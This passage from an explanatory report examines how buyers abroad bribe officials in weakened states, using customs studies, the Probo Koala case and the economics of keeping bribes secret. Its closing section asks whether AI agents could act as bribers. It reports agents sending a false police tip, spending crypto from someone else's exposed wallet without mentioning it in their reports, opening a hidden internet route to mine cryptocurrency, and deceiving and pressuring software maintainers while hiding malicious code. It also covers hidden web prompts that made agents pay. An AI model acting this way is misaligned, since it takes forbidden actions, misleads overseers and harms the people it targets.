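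A bribe to a forklift supervisor may delay other people's cargo, but it doesn't change the tariff. Durban's 35 per cent is therefore weaker evidence about the state of its customs controls than Maputo's 53 per cent. Filing documents online seems to have helped, although the computer system in Toamasina also allowed IT staff to start taking bribes.

Sequeira and Djankov's data from Maputo show that a valuable favour isn't always expensive. Traders who bribed their way out of a tariff there often paid only 0.2 per cent of the duty owed, which would be $100 on a duty of $50,000. The data don't settle why the bribes were so small. Perhaps the officials saw little risk in the favour and each knew that the agent could try somebody else.

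Competition between the ports did not push bribes down as simple theory predicts, even though many South African firms could use either one. Firms whose goods were exposed to extortion in Maputo sent them on average 319 kilometres further to avoid it, sometimes at a higher cost than the bribe itself. The firms said the uncertainty bothered them more than the expense. Customs officials in Maputo might stay in a post for as little as six weeks, so they had little to gain from keeping a customer.

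All these figures depend on agents' reports of their own bribes. As a check, observers accompanied the agents on some shipments, and the agents reported 15 per cent fewer bribes on those. The observers thought their presence had prevented some deals. If so, the reports from unobserved shipments are a better guide to how often agents usually pay bribes.

### The Probo Koala

The studies above deal with tax, tolls and weight limits. In Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, officials approved something much more harmful.

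In July 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a tanker chartered by the commodities trader Trafigura, tried to unload waste in Amsterdam. The waste came from a chemical process Trafigura had used on board to make cheap petrol. The waste company there found it more toxic than expected and raised its quote from €30 to €1,000 a tonne, according to *L’affaire du «Probo Koala»* (2011), a report by the international human rights federation FIDH and its Ivorian members LIDHO and MIDH. Trafigura refused to pay, and the Dutch authorities let the ship leave with the waste.

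A company called Tommy was founded in Abidjan on 12 July, a week after the ship left Amsterdam. Trafigura's Ivorian subsidiary hired it to treat the waste. On 19 August and the following days, Tommy's subcontractors dumped 528 cubic metres of waste at the city dump and other places around Abidjan, some of them yards from homes. More than 100,000 people sought medical treatment. According to Amnesty International and Greenpeace's *The Toxic Truth* (2016), the authorities reported between 15 and 17 deaths. Trafigura has always disputed these figures, and experts in a later English case said they could not directly link the waste to the deaths and serious injuries.

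Several approvals made this possible. The port let the ship in, and Tommy had a licence. Trafigura adds in *The Probo Koala incident* (2022) that an experienced port agent had recommended Tommy, that the port authorities approved the discharge and that police were among those present. Amnesty International and Greenpeace nevertheless describe both the import and the dumping as illegal. The permission to unload at the quay did not cover dumping the waste near houses, but the dumping could not have happened without it.

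That November, an Ivorian commission of inquiry blamed port and customs officials, the transport and environment ministries, and local authorities, according to VOA. It also noted that Tommy had charged a sixteenth of the Amsterdam estimate, which should have raised suspicion. ENN reported that the commission found corruption and negligence among officials, including cabinet ministers. But the commission had no power to punish anyone, and its general finding of corruption does not establish that a particular person bribed a particular official.

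The bribery seems never to have been proved in court. In 2007, twenty victims filed a complaint in Paris accusing two Trafigura executives of bribing foreign officials, among other offences. By 2011, the only people serving sentences in Côte d'Ivoire were two representatives of local companies, who had received 20 and five years. FIDH, LIDHO and MIDH call them scapegoats and say the Ivorian courts left senior officials and Trafigura alone. Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught* records that Trafigura paid $198 million in a settlement under which charges were dropped. In July 2026, UN experts said thousands of victims were still waiting for justice or compensation (JURIST, *UN experts say victims of Trafigura's toxic waste disposal await justice*, 2026).

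If all the bodies that the commission blamed had been watching closely, anyone who wanted to get the waste past them would have had to win over at least five offices. The negligence meant that some didn't need to be won over, because a buyer doesn't have to pay an official who doesn't read the form or who assumes that the port has already checked. The number of people with the power to stop something is therefore only an upper limit on how many a buyer has to pay, and the real number may be much lower in a country where staff have gone unpaid for a year.

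The dumping came to light without any official talking, because residents could smell the waste and fell ill. Investigators could then use the paperwork to compare the date Tommy was created with the ship's movements. With weapons or forged certificates of origin, there may be no smell to alert anyone, so exposure would depend more on whether the people who know about them talk.

### Buying a permit once and a silence every month

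Abidjan also illustrates how, once an official has signed a permit, other officials who rely on the signature have no reason to ask for more. The buyer pays once and can use the permit until somebody checks or revokes it, perhaps even without the signatory's continued goodwill.

Silence has no such end point. Everyone who knows about the deal can reveal it this month, next month or in three years' time, after a quarrel or a change of government. If n people know, and each has a probability r of talking in any month, the chance that nobody has talked after m months is

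(1 − r)^(n × m)

Suppose eight officials like the port inspector know about a prohibited shipment. At $567 each, their cooperation costs $4,536, which is trivial for a smuggling network. But if each has a 1 per cent chance of talking in any month, the chance that nobody talks for a year is 0.99^96, or about 0.38. With only three officials, it is 0.99^36, or about 0.70.

| People who know | Cost at $567 each | Chance the secret lasts one year | Chance it lasts five years |
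|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $567 | 89% | 55% |
| 3 | $1,701 | 70% | 16% |
| 8 | $4,536 | 38% | Less than 1% |

With eight people, the secret is more likely than not to get out within nine months. In this example, the number of people is a much bigger obstacle than the money.

The inputs are invented, since nobody has measured how likely a bribed official is to talk in a given month, and the $567 comes from a hypothetical inspector who was selling a routine favour. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently whether to talk, which is probably wrong. Eight men who owe their jobs to the same patron may all keep quiet for as long as he is in power. In the extreme case where either all of them talk or none does, the secret is as safe with eight men as with one, and has an 89 per cent chance of lasting the year. If the patron loses power, the monthly risk could jump for all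 of them at once.

The $567 is also too low if each official considers the risk that another will leak. It is based on a one-in-ten chance of losing the job. If any leak would get all eight dismissed, each faces a 62 per cent chance of dismissal within the year. His odds of dismissal are then about 1.6 instead of 1/9, which raises his reservation bribe to roughly $8,300. The total is about $66,000 for eight officials, compared with $6,700 for three, so the cost of silence can grow much faster than the number of people who have to keep it.

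In a weakened state, however, a leak may not lead to any dismissals, in which case the officials would still be cheap to bribe. The buyer might have much more to fear if his bank, his customers or a foreign prosecutor learned of the deal. Eight unpaid officials could therefore be easy to bribe but very bad at keeping his secret.

Some officials will also refuse. If four out of five officials in an office would take a bribe, and the briber needs three particular ones, the chance that all three will accept is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. If eight are needed, it is 17 per cent. These chances are again calculated as if each official decided independently. Officials in the same office tend to be corrupt or honest together, which would make both figures higher. Each official who refuses knows about the offer and has taken no money that would incriminate him.

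But knowledge of a corrupt deal threatens it only if it reaches someone who will act. Lorry drivers in Aceh had known about the checkpoint payments for years and felt no shame about making them. In April 2006, Olken and Barron's first results came out at a press conference and led the provincial newspaper for four days. About two weeks later, the police raided an illegal checkpoint, and the number of checkpoints in the province fell by more than a quarter, though the exact drop depends on the estimation method. The 1 per cent in the example should therefore be the chance of telling someone able and willing to act. Where the official's own superiors are in on the deal, that person may be a journalist, a UN investigator or a customs officer in the cargo's destination country.

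## Whether a buyer abroad can make the bargain hold

No court will enforce a bribe. If an importer abroad sends a port inspector $567 to clear a container, the inspector can keep the money and do nothing, and the importer can't sue him as he could sue a supplier who never delivered a forklift. The inspector can also wait until the container is on the quay, running up storage charges, and ask for another $2,000. He can report the importer or sell what he knows to a competitor.

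Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, examined how people who pay and take bribes manage without courts. Every exchange has *transaction costs*, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure he keeps to them. These are higher for bribery because both sides must act in secret. The favour also usually comes some time after the payment, and by then the official may have changed his mind or moved to another job. He may also have promised something he couldn't deliver. Lambsdorff and Teksoz repeat a story about a senior official in New Delhi who told a friend that he might not be able to speed up a file, but could stop one immediately.

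After a successful deal, each side can expose the other, which can keep both quiet for years, but only while both have something to lose. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's former spy chief, was in prison awaiting trial when he reportedly demanded $700,000 from an electoral official for keeping quiet about vote-rigging. He got nothing, because a lawyer on the official's staff made the demand public. Lambsdorff and Teksoz doubt that Montesinos would have made the threat while he was in power, when exposure would have hurt him as much as the official.

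### What a buyer can check from a distance

Some favours are much easier than others for a buyer in another country to verify.

| Favour | What the buyer can see | What he can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A permit | A document arrives | Whether other officials will honour it |
| A clearance | The cargo leaves the port | Whether it would have left anyway |
| A missed inspection | Nobody opens the container | Whether anybody would have opened it |
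| Silence | No investigation so far | Whether the official has already told someone |

A missed inspection is the easiest favour for an official to fake. If a post inspects one lorry in fifty, an official can promise fifty importers that he will leave their lorries alone, do nothing, and disappoint only one of them on average. He could refund that one and keep 98 per cent of the money. The fraud works better the less a post inspects, so it suits an office where staff have gone unpaid. It does no further damage to oversight, because the lorries that got through would have done so without a bribe.

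Lambsdorff (2009), in *Making corrupt deals*, quotes a 1985 horoscope from a New Delhi newspaper: "If paying a bribe to anyone, see that the job is done." A buyer in another country would find this hard to do, particularly when paying for information.

In October 2022, US prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Guochun He and Zheng Wang with trying to obstruct the prosecution of a Chinese telecommunications company, which the Macau Daily Times identifies as Huawei. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Intelligence Officers Charged with Obstruction of Justice*, the two had been directing an employee of a US law enforcement agency since 2019.

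In October 2021 the employee sent them one page of what looked like a secret memorandum on the prosecutors' strategy. The employee was working for the FBI, and the US government had made up the documents. Guochun He replied that the page was "exactly what I am waiting for" and paid about $41,000 in bitcoin, then about $20,000 more a year later.

As the defendant in the case, the company might have been better able to judge the page. Guochun He allegedly told the employee that the company had given no positive feedback and wanted to talk to the employee directly, but that he had refused because it was too dangerous. If so, secrecy kept the company from questioning the employee.

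These are allegations, and the two men were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. An unpaid official in a bankrupt state is also unlikely to have the support of an agency like the FBI. But he could invent a document and sell it on his own, and a buyer with less experience than an intelligence service would probably find the fake even harder to detect.

Criminals who bribed support staff for Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, could more easily check what they had bought. Coinbase (2025) disclosed that the criminals had persuaded a small group of overseas agents, with offers of cash, to copy customer records. The agents worked for outside contractors, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025). Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported that the records covered less than 1 per cent of the exchange's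 monthly users, which was still tens of thousands of people.

The criminals then used the records to trick customers into sending them money. The buyer can use a copied record immediately, and the agent who supplied it can't take it back. Once he has handed it over, he has little left to bargain with, and the buyer doesn't need him to stay loyal or even keep his job.

In the months before May 2025, Coinbase noticed that some agents were collecting information they didn't need for their work. It dismissed them and warned customers who might have been affected. On 11 May, someone emailed the company demanding $20 million in bitcoin for not publishing the data. According to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025), the company concluded only after this email that the dismissed agents had been part of a single campaign. It refused to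 pay and offered $20 million for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction. It estimated that the breach would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

Coinbase is the clearest case here of outsiders bribing gatekeepers from a distance. However, its agents could do what they were bribed to do at a keyboard, while an inspector has to clear a cargo at a particular place and time, perhaps in front of colleagues. The attackers also needed only some of the agents to cooperate, whereas a smuggler may need the one inspector on duty.

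### Why an official would keep his word

Lambsdorff and Nell, in *Let Them Take Gifts, and Cheat Those Who Seek Influence*, set out a model of an official who has already taken the money and is deciding whether to deliver. Doing the favour exposes him to an additional penalty. Cheating costs him standing among people who hear about it, and may provoke the buyer into informing on him. In slightly simplified notation:

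- S is what he loses in standing if he cheats.
- T is the penalty for taking the money, and E is the extra penalty for doing the favour.
- p is the chance that the authorities find out without the buyer's help.
- c is the chance that the buyer informs on him after being cheated, and i is the chance that the buyer informs on him after getting the favour.

He delivers if

S + (c − i)(1 − p)T > (i + p − ip)E

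The left side is what cheating costs him, and the right side is what the favour costs him.

For example, suppose the port inspector with side income would lose $5,100 if his superiors caught him taking a bribe, and another $2,000 if he had also done the favour. The chance that they catch him without the broker informing, p, is one in ten. A local customs broker would never inform on him after getting the favour, but there is a 30 per cent chance that he would after being cheated. Cheating the broker would also lose the inspector $1,000 worth of business from other brokers. Cheating therefore costs him 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 5,100, or $2,377, while doing the favour costs him 0.1 × 2,000, or $200, so he delivers.

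If the buyer is a stranger abroad who knows nobody at the port and has no way to complain, the inspector loses nothing by cheating. Doing the favour would still cost him $200, so he keeps the money and does nothing.

The ability to report an official doesn't necessarily help a buyer abroad enforce the bargain. A local buyer has a reason to keep quiet once he has the favour, because the police could punish him for accepting it, but a buyer beyond the reach of the law does not. If the buyer abroad is as likely to inform on an official who delivers as on one who cheats, the threat of being reported doesn't affect whether the official delivers.

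People do retaliate out of anger, though. Lambsdorff and Nell cite a review of laboratory experiments in which participants punished hostile acts consistently but rewarded friendly ones less reliably. A cheated buyer might therefore expose the official even if he gained nothing by it. But in a state that no longer disciplines anyone, T is close to zero and exposure would do the official little harm. E is then close to zero too, so the official has little reason to refuse the favour and is more likely to ask for extra money first.

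The model covers a single deal. If the buyer will need the inspector again next month, the inspector has a reason to protect future payments, but only if they exceed $567. That amount just compensates him for his risk, so he would lose nothing by forgoing it. At $800, he gains $233 each time. If the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each month, he can expect nine more payments on average, worth about $2,100 after allowing for the risk. If the chance is 50 per cent, he can expect one more, worth $233. Becker and Stigler's argument about wages also applies to bribes, because the buyer, like the state, has to pay more than the minimum to give the official something to lose.

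Officials in a failing state may not expect to stay in their posts long enough for the promise of future business to hold them to a bargain. A buyer who wants a single shipment of weapons released has no such business to offer, so the most dangerous favours may also be the hardest to secure.

An official may keep a corrupt bargain to protect his *reputation* with other buyers, even if he doesn't expect to deal with the same buyer again. Lambsdorff and Teksoz distinguish this from *repetition*, where he keeps his word so that the same buyer will pay him again. An official known for keeping corrupt promises will attract more buyers, but he can't advertise, so the people who know about him are mostly those who already do business at the port.

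Lambsdorff and Teksoz expect bribery to grow out of legal relationships, where the partners already have ways of punishing each other. In Potsdam, in eastern Germany, the director of a bank branch wanted a city-owned building site. His tennis partner was the city official in charge of construction. The director got his building permit before the normal procedure had finished, and the city preferred his bank to a competitor. In return, the bank gave the official an option to buy a mansion for well below market price.

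Even this deal failed. The mayor moved staff around in the construction office, and the bank's senior management declared the option void. Years later, two of the official's friends accused the director of demanding personal payments for bank loans. The director retaliated by revealing the original deal. He received a 30-month prison sentence, and the official lost his post in 1998.

The two men in Potsdam were friends, lived in the same city, did legal business together and had a legally certified option. A buyer abroad usually starts with none of these advantages. He can send as much money as a local buyer, but he can't easily find out whether the official is reliable, whether a colleague could overrule the official, or whether a superior will take half the money and ask for more.

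### What a middleman adds

An intermediary, such as a customs broker, can help a buyer abroad enforce the bargain. The University of Göttingen's *Corrupt Transactions*, an outline for a 2002 research workshop, notes that middlemen can identify corrupt partners and monitor whether officials keep their promises. This gives officials a reason to build a reputation for reliability. Samuel and Mishra's *Corruption and hold-up* (2012) describes the danger that an official will accept a bribe for a licence and then withhold it, and says that firms frequently employ middlemen to avoid this.

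A broker has more leverage over an inspector than an importer with a single container does, because an inspector who cheated one of the broker's clients could lose bribes from all the others. The importer could threaten only to send that container elsewhere.

But the buyer now has to enforce a second bargain, with the broker. The broker may pocket the money and report that the inspector refused, pass on only half, or raise his fee once the container is at sea. A foreigner can probably assess a broker more easily than an inspector, because the broker has a business address and customers who can vouch for him, but the buyer can't sue him for failing to deliver a bribe either. The Göttingen outline was cautious about how useful middlemen are to corrupt parties and said the question still needed proper analysis.

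The OECD's *Typologies on the Role of Intermediaries in International Business Transactions* notes that many intermediaries work lawfully, although many bribe foreign officials. An assessor can't treat the presence of brokers at a port as evidence of corruption, since importers who follow the rules use them too.

Wage collapse may increase the number of middlemen. Lambsdorff and Nell cite research on Tanzania by Fjeldstad and Tungodden, who argued that cuts to the customs service backfired because some officers who lost their jobs became middlemen with trusted contacts inside, and corruption returned to its original level. Officials who leave because the state has stopped paying them also have such contacts, and they know which former colleagues are likely to refuse a bribe.

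### Buyers with people on the spot

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is probably the best-known example of a rich outsider buying access in a weakened state. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring thousands. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), whose study *Aum Shinrikyo* draws partly on interviews with former leaders, note that the cult had already carried out chemical and biological attacks that received less attention.

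The cult became active in Russia in 1991. Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations went to Moscow to investigate, and their findings appear in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). They confirmed that the cult had bought a daily hour on one of Russia's largest radio stations under a three-year contract. A Russian press report put the price at $800,000 a year. The justice ministry registered the cult as a religious organisation in June 1992. A Soviet-made transport helicopter passed through Japanese customs in 1994. According to an official Japanese document, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, met several senior politicians.

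Aum had people in Russia who could see whether the radio programme went out and whether the helicopter existed. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who led its expansion there, visited 21 times between 1992 and 1995 and spent 180 days in the country. A committee of the Russian parliament put the cult's local following at 35,000.

It is much less clear how much of this involved bribery. Oleg Lobov, who was secretary of Russia's Security Council by 1995, was at the centre of the allegations. The Senate staff cited press reports that he had received anywhere from $500,000 to $100 million. A French newspaper claimed he had received more than $5 million (Jamestown Foundation, *French Paper Ties Yeltsin Aid to Aum Sect*). In 1997 a senior member of the cult testified that Lobov had received about $79,000 for information on producing sarin (Jamestown Foundation, *Former Russian Security Chief Implicated in 1995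 Tokyo Attack*). Lobov told Russian prosecutors that he had not passed on information or taken money (Jamestown Foundation, *Ex-Security Chief Denies Ties to Japanese Cult*).

The highest of these figures is more than a thousand times the lowest, so none is much of a guide to prices. The Senate staff could not confirm most of the allegations about Russian officials. They reported press claims that Russian investigators were looking into an alleged bribe to a former member of parliament over the helicopter.

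There were limits to what Aum could buy. Hayakawa's papers included the question of how much a nuclear warhead costs, with several prices, but the Senate staff could not tell whether he had ever discussed one with a seller. Ukraine's government ignored the cult's request for recognition, and officials in the capital of Belarus refused to let it open a branch. In Russia, the justice ministry annulled its registration on technical grounds in July 1994. The Moscow authorities registered it again a few weeks later, but after the subway attack a court banned all its activities and ordered it to pay about $4 million, despite any protection it may have bought.

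Investors in South-East Asia's scam compounds have protected their businesses for much longer. Criminal groups run online frauds from these compounds, often using workers they have trafficked. When China cracked down on online gambling, investors moved to Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. There they could obtain land, licences and security guarantees through officials, tycoons and military intermediaries, according to Loughlin (2025). Developers partnered with members of the local elite who could protect them. DW reported in 2026 that armed or politically connected groups were protecting some centres.

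A local partner in such a business has a continuing reason to protect it. If police close the compound, he loses his share of the income, and perhaps his investment in a casino or industrial zone too. The investor can tell that the protection is working as long as the compound stays open. This is close to what Lambsdorff and Teksoz describe, where a legal business relationship helps sustain a corrupt one. But the investor also has to put up buildings, which exposes him to hold-up because the partner can raise his price once they are finished.

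The groups have ample money for protection. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) summarises a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimate that scams across East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand caused losses of up to $114.1 billion in 2025. That is a high estimate, and not all of the money went to compounds. But even a thousandth of it would be $114 million, nearly ten times South Sudan's monthly salary budget.

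Local protection did little against governments that the partners did not control. Dawn reported that by early 2025, authorities in China, Thailand and Myanmar were cracking down on compounds near the Thai–Myanmar border, and Thailand had cut off electricity, fuel and internet access. The syndicates moved to other places with weak governance and high corruption. In Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC described their expansion abroad as partly a hedge against further disruption. According to B360, Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, said that raids had destroyed centres but stopped none of the operations, some of which moved into villas.

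The investors were foreigners, but they had staff and property in the country, so they were not strictly remote buyers. UNODC's findings also cover the people they worked through. Seneviratne reported that, at the launch of a UNODC report, an analyst named lawyers, accountants and maritime companies among those serving organised crime. A foreign group that can hire such people has a local presence of sorts, even if its leaders never visit.

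### Willingness to sell and actual sales

An unpaid expert with dangerous knowledge poses a similar problem to an unpaid gatekeeper. In 1996, staff at Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, had gone more than five months without pay, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Western governments feared that such people would sell their skills to hostile states, so they funded grants and research projects to keep them at home.

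Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, published in 2005, tested whether Western aid to Russian scientists worked by surveying 602 physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. According to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, 25 per cent of those who had never received a Western grant were willing to move to one of these countries, compared with 12 per cent of grant recipients. Scientists who had worked on weapons were as willing as the others. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing.

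Deborah Ball concluded that the grants worked, and the difference suggests that hardship makes people more willing to sell. But scientists who win Western grants may already have had better prospects or more sympathy for the West. A grant also brings foreign colleagues and the hope of another grant, so the survey can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of having prospects to lose.

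Far fewer scientists seem to have acted on this willingness. Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to work as traders and handymen. Saying yes to a researcher commits a scientist to nothing, whereas moving to North Korea means leaving home and possibly never returning. Some scientists may never have had an offer, and some sales may have stayed secret. Still, the gap between the fifth who said they were willing and the few reported to have sold secrets is a reason not to treat survey answers as a forecast of sales.

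The survey also asked about moving abroad. Such a move solves much of the buyer's problem, because a government that employs a scientist in its own laboratory can watch him work and stop paying him if he produces nothing. A scientist who stays in Russia and sends documents could be making them up. A buyer can't bring gatekeepers abroad to watch them, because their value lies in the posts they hold.

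### The purchases nobody hears about

Known cases are a poor guide to how often such bribes succeed, because deals that satisfied everyone are less likely to reach a court. Lambsdorff and Nell note that prosecutors often depend on insiders, and insiders tend to talk after a quarrel.

Publicly known cases can greatly understate how often bribery from abroad succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers abroad pay 100 bribes, of which 60 succeed. If 2 per cent of the successes and half of the failures come to light, the public will hear of about one success and 20 failures. About 94 per cent of the known bribes will have failed, although most bribes worked. An assessor therefore can't be reassured by a list of failed bribes.

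Police operations also add to the number of known failures, since the buyers in the FBI case had almost no chance of succeeding. Other cases become known because of what happened afterwards. Investigators looked closely at Aum's dealings in Russia only after the subway attack, and Coinbase disclosed the bribery after receiving a ransom demand. Such cases are less biased towards failed deals, but they leave out purchases whose effects nobody noticed.

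In the purchases that worked, at least for a while, the buyer could see what he was getting, whether it was a radio programme, a set of customer records or a compound that stayed open. Aum and the scam investors also had people on the spot, and the investors' local partners earned money for as long as the arrangement lasted. The Coinbase attackers needed each agent only until he had copied the records, so they could do without a lasting relationship. Where buyers needed continuing protection, it lasted only while the protectors had power over anyone who might intervene.

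Money helps a buyer abroad mainly by letting him try again when an official takes a bribe and doesn't deliver. If one official in three delivers, a buyer who pays $567 each time will spend about $1,700 on average to get one success. But every failed attempt leaves another person who could expose him. A local broker who knows whom to ask could avoid most of that risk. An assessor worried about a distant buyer should find out which brokers, agents and former officials around the post could act for him, and how much business they already do with its staff.

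## Whether an AI system could be the buyer

There seems to be no documented case of an AI system bribing an official. The closest case involved a false tip to the police and no money. On 18 July 2026, an *AI agent* (a model that can take actions such as browsing websites and filling in forms) used a public web page to write to the Philadelphia police, falsely claiming to have information about an unsolved murder. The agent's developer, the American company Anthropic, had told it not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly barred it from submitting forms, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*. A spam filter caught the tip, and no investigator saw it. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) adds that an Anthropic agent filed 20 incomplete visa applications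 with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

No AI system is known to have bribed an official, but that is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic took ten weeks to discover the false tip, even though the agent was part of the company's own automated testing. A criminal group that used an agent to bribe a customs officer would have no reason to tell anyone, so the public would mostly hear about deals that went wrong, as it does with human buyers.

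It also matters who wants the favour. A smuggling network could have an agent write its messages and send its payments, but the network would still be the buyer, with its own money and people. An agent might also turn to bribery without being asked, for example because it needs an official's signature to finish a task its owner has set. It would have to be inclined to bribe, and it would then have to get money, find the right official, persuade him and make sure he kept the bargain.

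### Getting money and keeping it

The sums are small. The hypothetical port inspector would accept $567 for a routine favour, so an agent could pay him from a modest budget provided by its owner. Raising money is a problem only for an agent that has no budget or whose owner would object.

The most systematic test of this ability is *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It measures the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without human help, including getting money. AISI tested seven models in a closed environment with simulated versions of outside services. The models handled cryptocurrency transactions well and had some success in persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at an identity check of the kind banks use for new customers. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using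 the ordinary financial system without human helpers.

The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but AISI allowed ten attempts at each task and required only one success. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time will reach 50 per cent on that measure. This is a reasonable way to score attempts at renting a server, because a failed attempt has few consequences. It would overstate the ability of a model that had to bribe people, because every official who turns down an offer knows that somebody made it.

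RepliBench is also older than the models involved in the incidents of 2026, and AISI expected better image generation to improve results on the identity check substantially. Later models can also steal money. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose*, reports that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex could drain funds 72 per cent of the time from vulnerable *smart contracts* (blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules). The figure covers only contracts with a flaw to exploit, so it doesn't show how much money the model could steal from contracts in general.

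A team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba found that its AI agent ROME had tried to start mining cryptocurrency (earning it by running calculations) during training, though nobody had told it to. According to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), ROME had opened a hidden route from its closed environment to the internet. This set off alarms, which ended the attempt.

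Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that on 26 June 2026, during internal training, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family spent test tokens from an account it had found, without OpenAI's permission. The model was working on a cryptocurrency trading application and had to deploy smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Deployment costs a fee in test tokens, which have no value outside testing, and OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet.

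The model first tried to get free test tokens and failed. Qazinform's *OpenAI agent used someone else’s crypto wallet to deploy contracts* reports that it then searched for accounts whose recovery phrases were public, checked 362 addresses and found one with enough tokens. It spent them, finished the job and did not mention in its final report where the tokens came from. OpenAI discovered this three months later, on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

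The model's reasoning is more relevant to bribery than the money is. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes passages in which the model considered whether using the funds was ethical, then called them "effectively abandoned" and went ahead. OpenAI concluded that a model can act on its own judgement of the likely harm when it doesn't have the owner's permission. An agent that judged an inspection a pointless formality might justify paying the inspector in much the same way. But the OpenAI model took tokens from an account that anyone with the phrase could open, so it didn't need anyone's agreement, whereas a briber needs the official to agree.

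AI agents can now send money easily. Currency News' *AI spending money* describes x402, a payment system that the internet company Cloudflare launched in September 2025 with Coinbase, the exchange whose support agents had taken bribes. When an AI agent requests something from a website, the site quotes a price, the agent pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, and the site delivers. Nobody has to log in or confirm the payment. Currency News also describes an agent that found a job on a platform for AI workers without its user asking it to.

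A payment system like x402 suits purchases that the seller delivers at once, such as data. An inspector can deliver only when the container arrives, perhaps weeks later, so instant payment just gets him the money sooner. A public employee who can't afford cooking gas may also have little use for a cryptocurrency that the local market doesn't accept.

Agents are less good at keeping their money. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records two campaigns in which attackers hid instructions in web pages, and agents that read the pages made payments their users had not authorised. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI AI agent mistakenly transfers entire memecoin holdings* (2026) reports that an agent gave all its holdings of a joke cryptocurrency to someone who had engaged with it online. That report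 gives little detail, and its claim that OpenAI developed the agent is doubtful, so the OECD entry is the better evidence. A dishonest broker who realised his client was an AI agent might find it easier to trick the agent than to bribe the inspector.

### Finding and persuading a gatekeeper

The best evidence of how an agent behaves towards a human gatekeeper comes from an accident. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and it had removed the commercial versions' safety restrictions. Some of the agents started acting against real people and organisations on the internet. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that ten of the 122 test runs showed problematic behaviour. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

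In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34.5 hours trying to get malicious code into a public software project. Maintainers decide which changes such a project accepts, so they are gatekeepers without the official title. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people to support its change, and sent messages to real people. According to Scientific American, it tried to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When somebody questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it.

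The agent worked out whose approval it needed without being told and kept trying for a day and a half, which is a good part of what a remote buyer has to do. However, AISI's incident report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

The agent relied on deception, and none of these accounts mentions an offer of money. An official has to understand a bribe to accept it, which gives him a secret he could sell and a reason to demand more money later. Deception avoids this risk because it works only if he doesn't understand what is happening, as when he clears a cargo because of a forged document. So an agent that was good at deceiving inspectors would have less reason to bribe them.

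*Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a software maintainer's account of an earlier case, in which an agent tried to shame him into accepting its changes to a widely used code library. The maintainer regarded it as the first case of its kind outside a laboratory. Daniel Feenberg, a reader of Schneier's blog, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the instructions its owner gave it. The objection is fair, and it would apply equally to the first reported bribe by an AI system. Unless investigators could recover the instructions, they might not be able to tell whether the agent acted on its own initiative or followed an order.

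Software maintainers are also unusually easy for an agent to find and contact. They work online, often under their own names, and anyone can send them a proposed change. An unpaid inspector at a land crossing may have no official email address. The person who matters might not be an inspector at all, as with the IT staff in Toamasina, and a stranger would have trouble finding that out.

### Bargains between AI agents

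A corrupt bargain has to last at least until the official delivers. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents keep private deals, but only deals they made with each other.

Five agents played a game for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.32 of each token it put in. The group did best if everyone contributed, but each agent earned more by holding back. Every five rounds, the agents elected one of themselves as manager, who could reward or punish the others. Candidates could send voters private messages before the election, and some offered rewards in exchange for votes, which is close to bribery.

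The researchers then gave the manager a salary of five tokens a round. The table shows how many private deals each model offered per 100 turns, where a turn is one agent playing one round.

| Model | Without a salary | With a salary |
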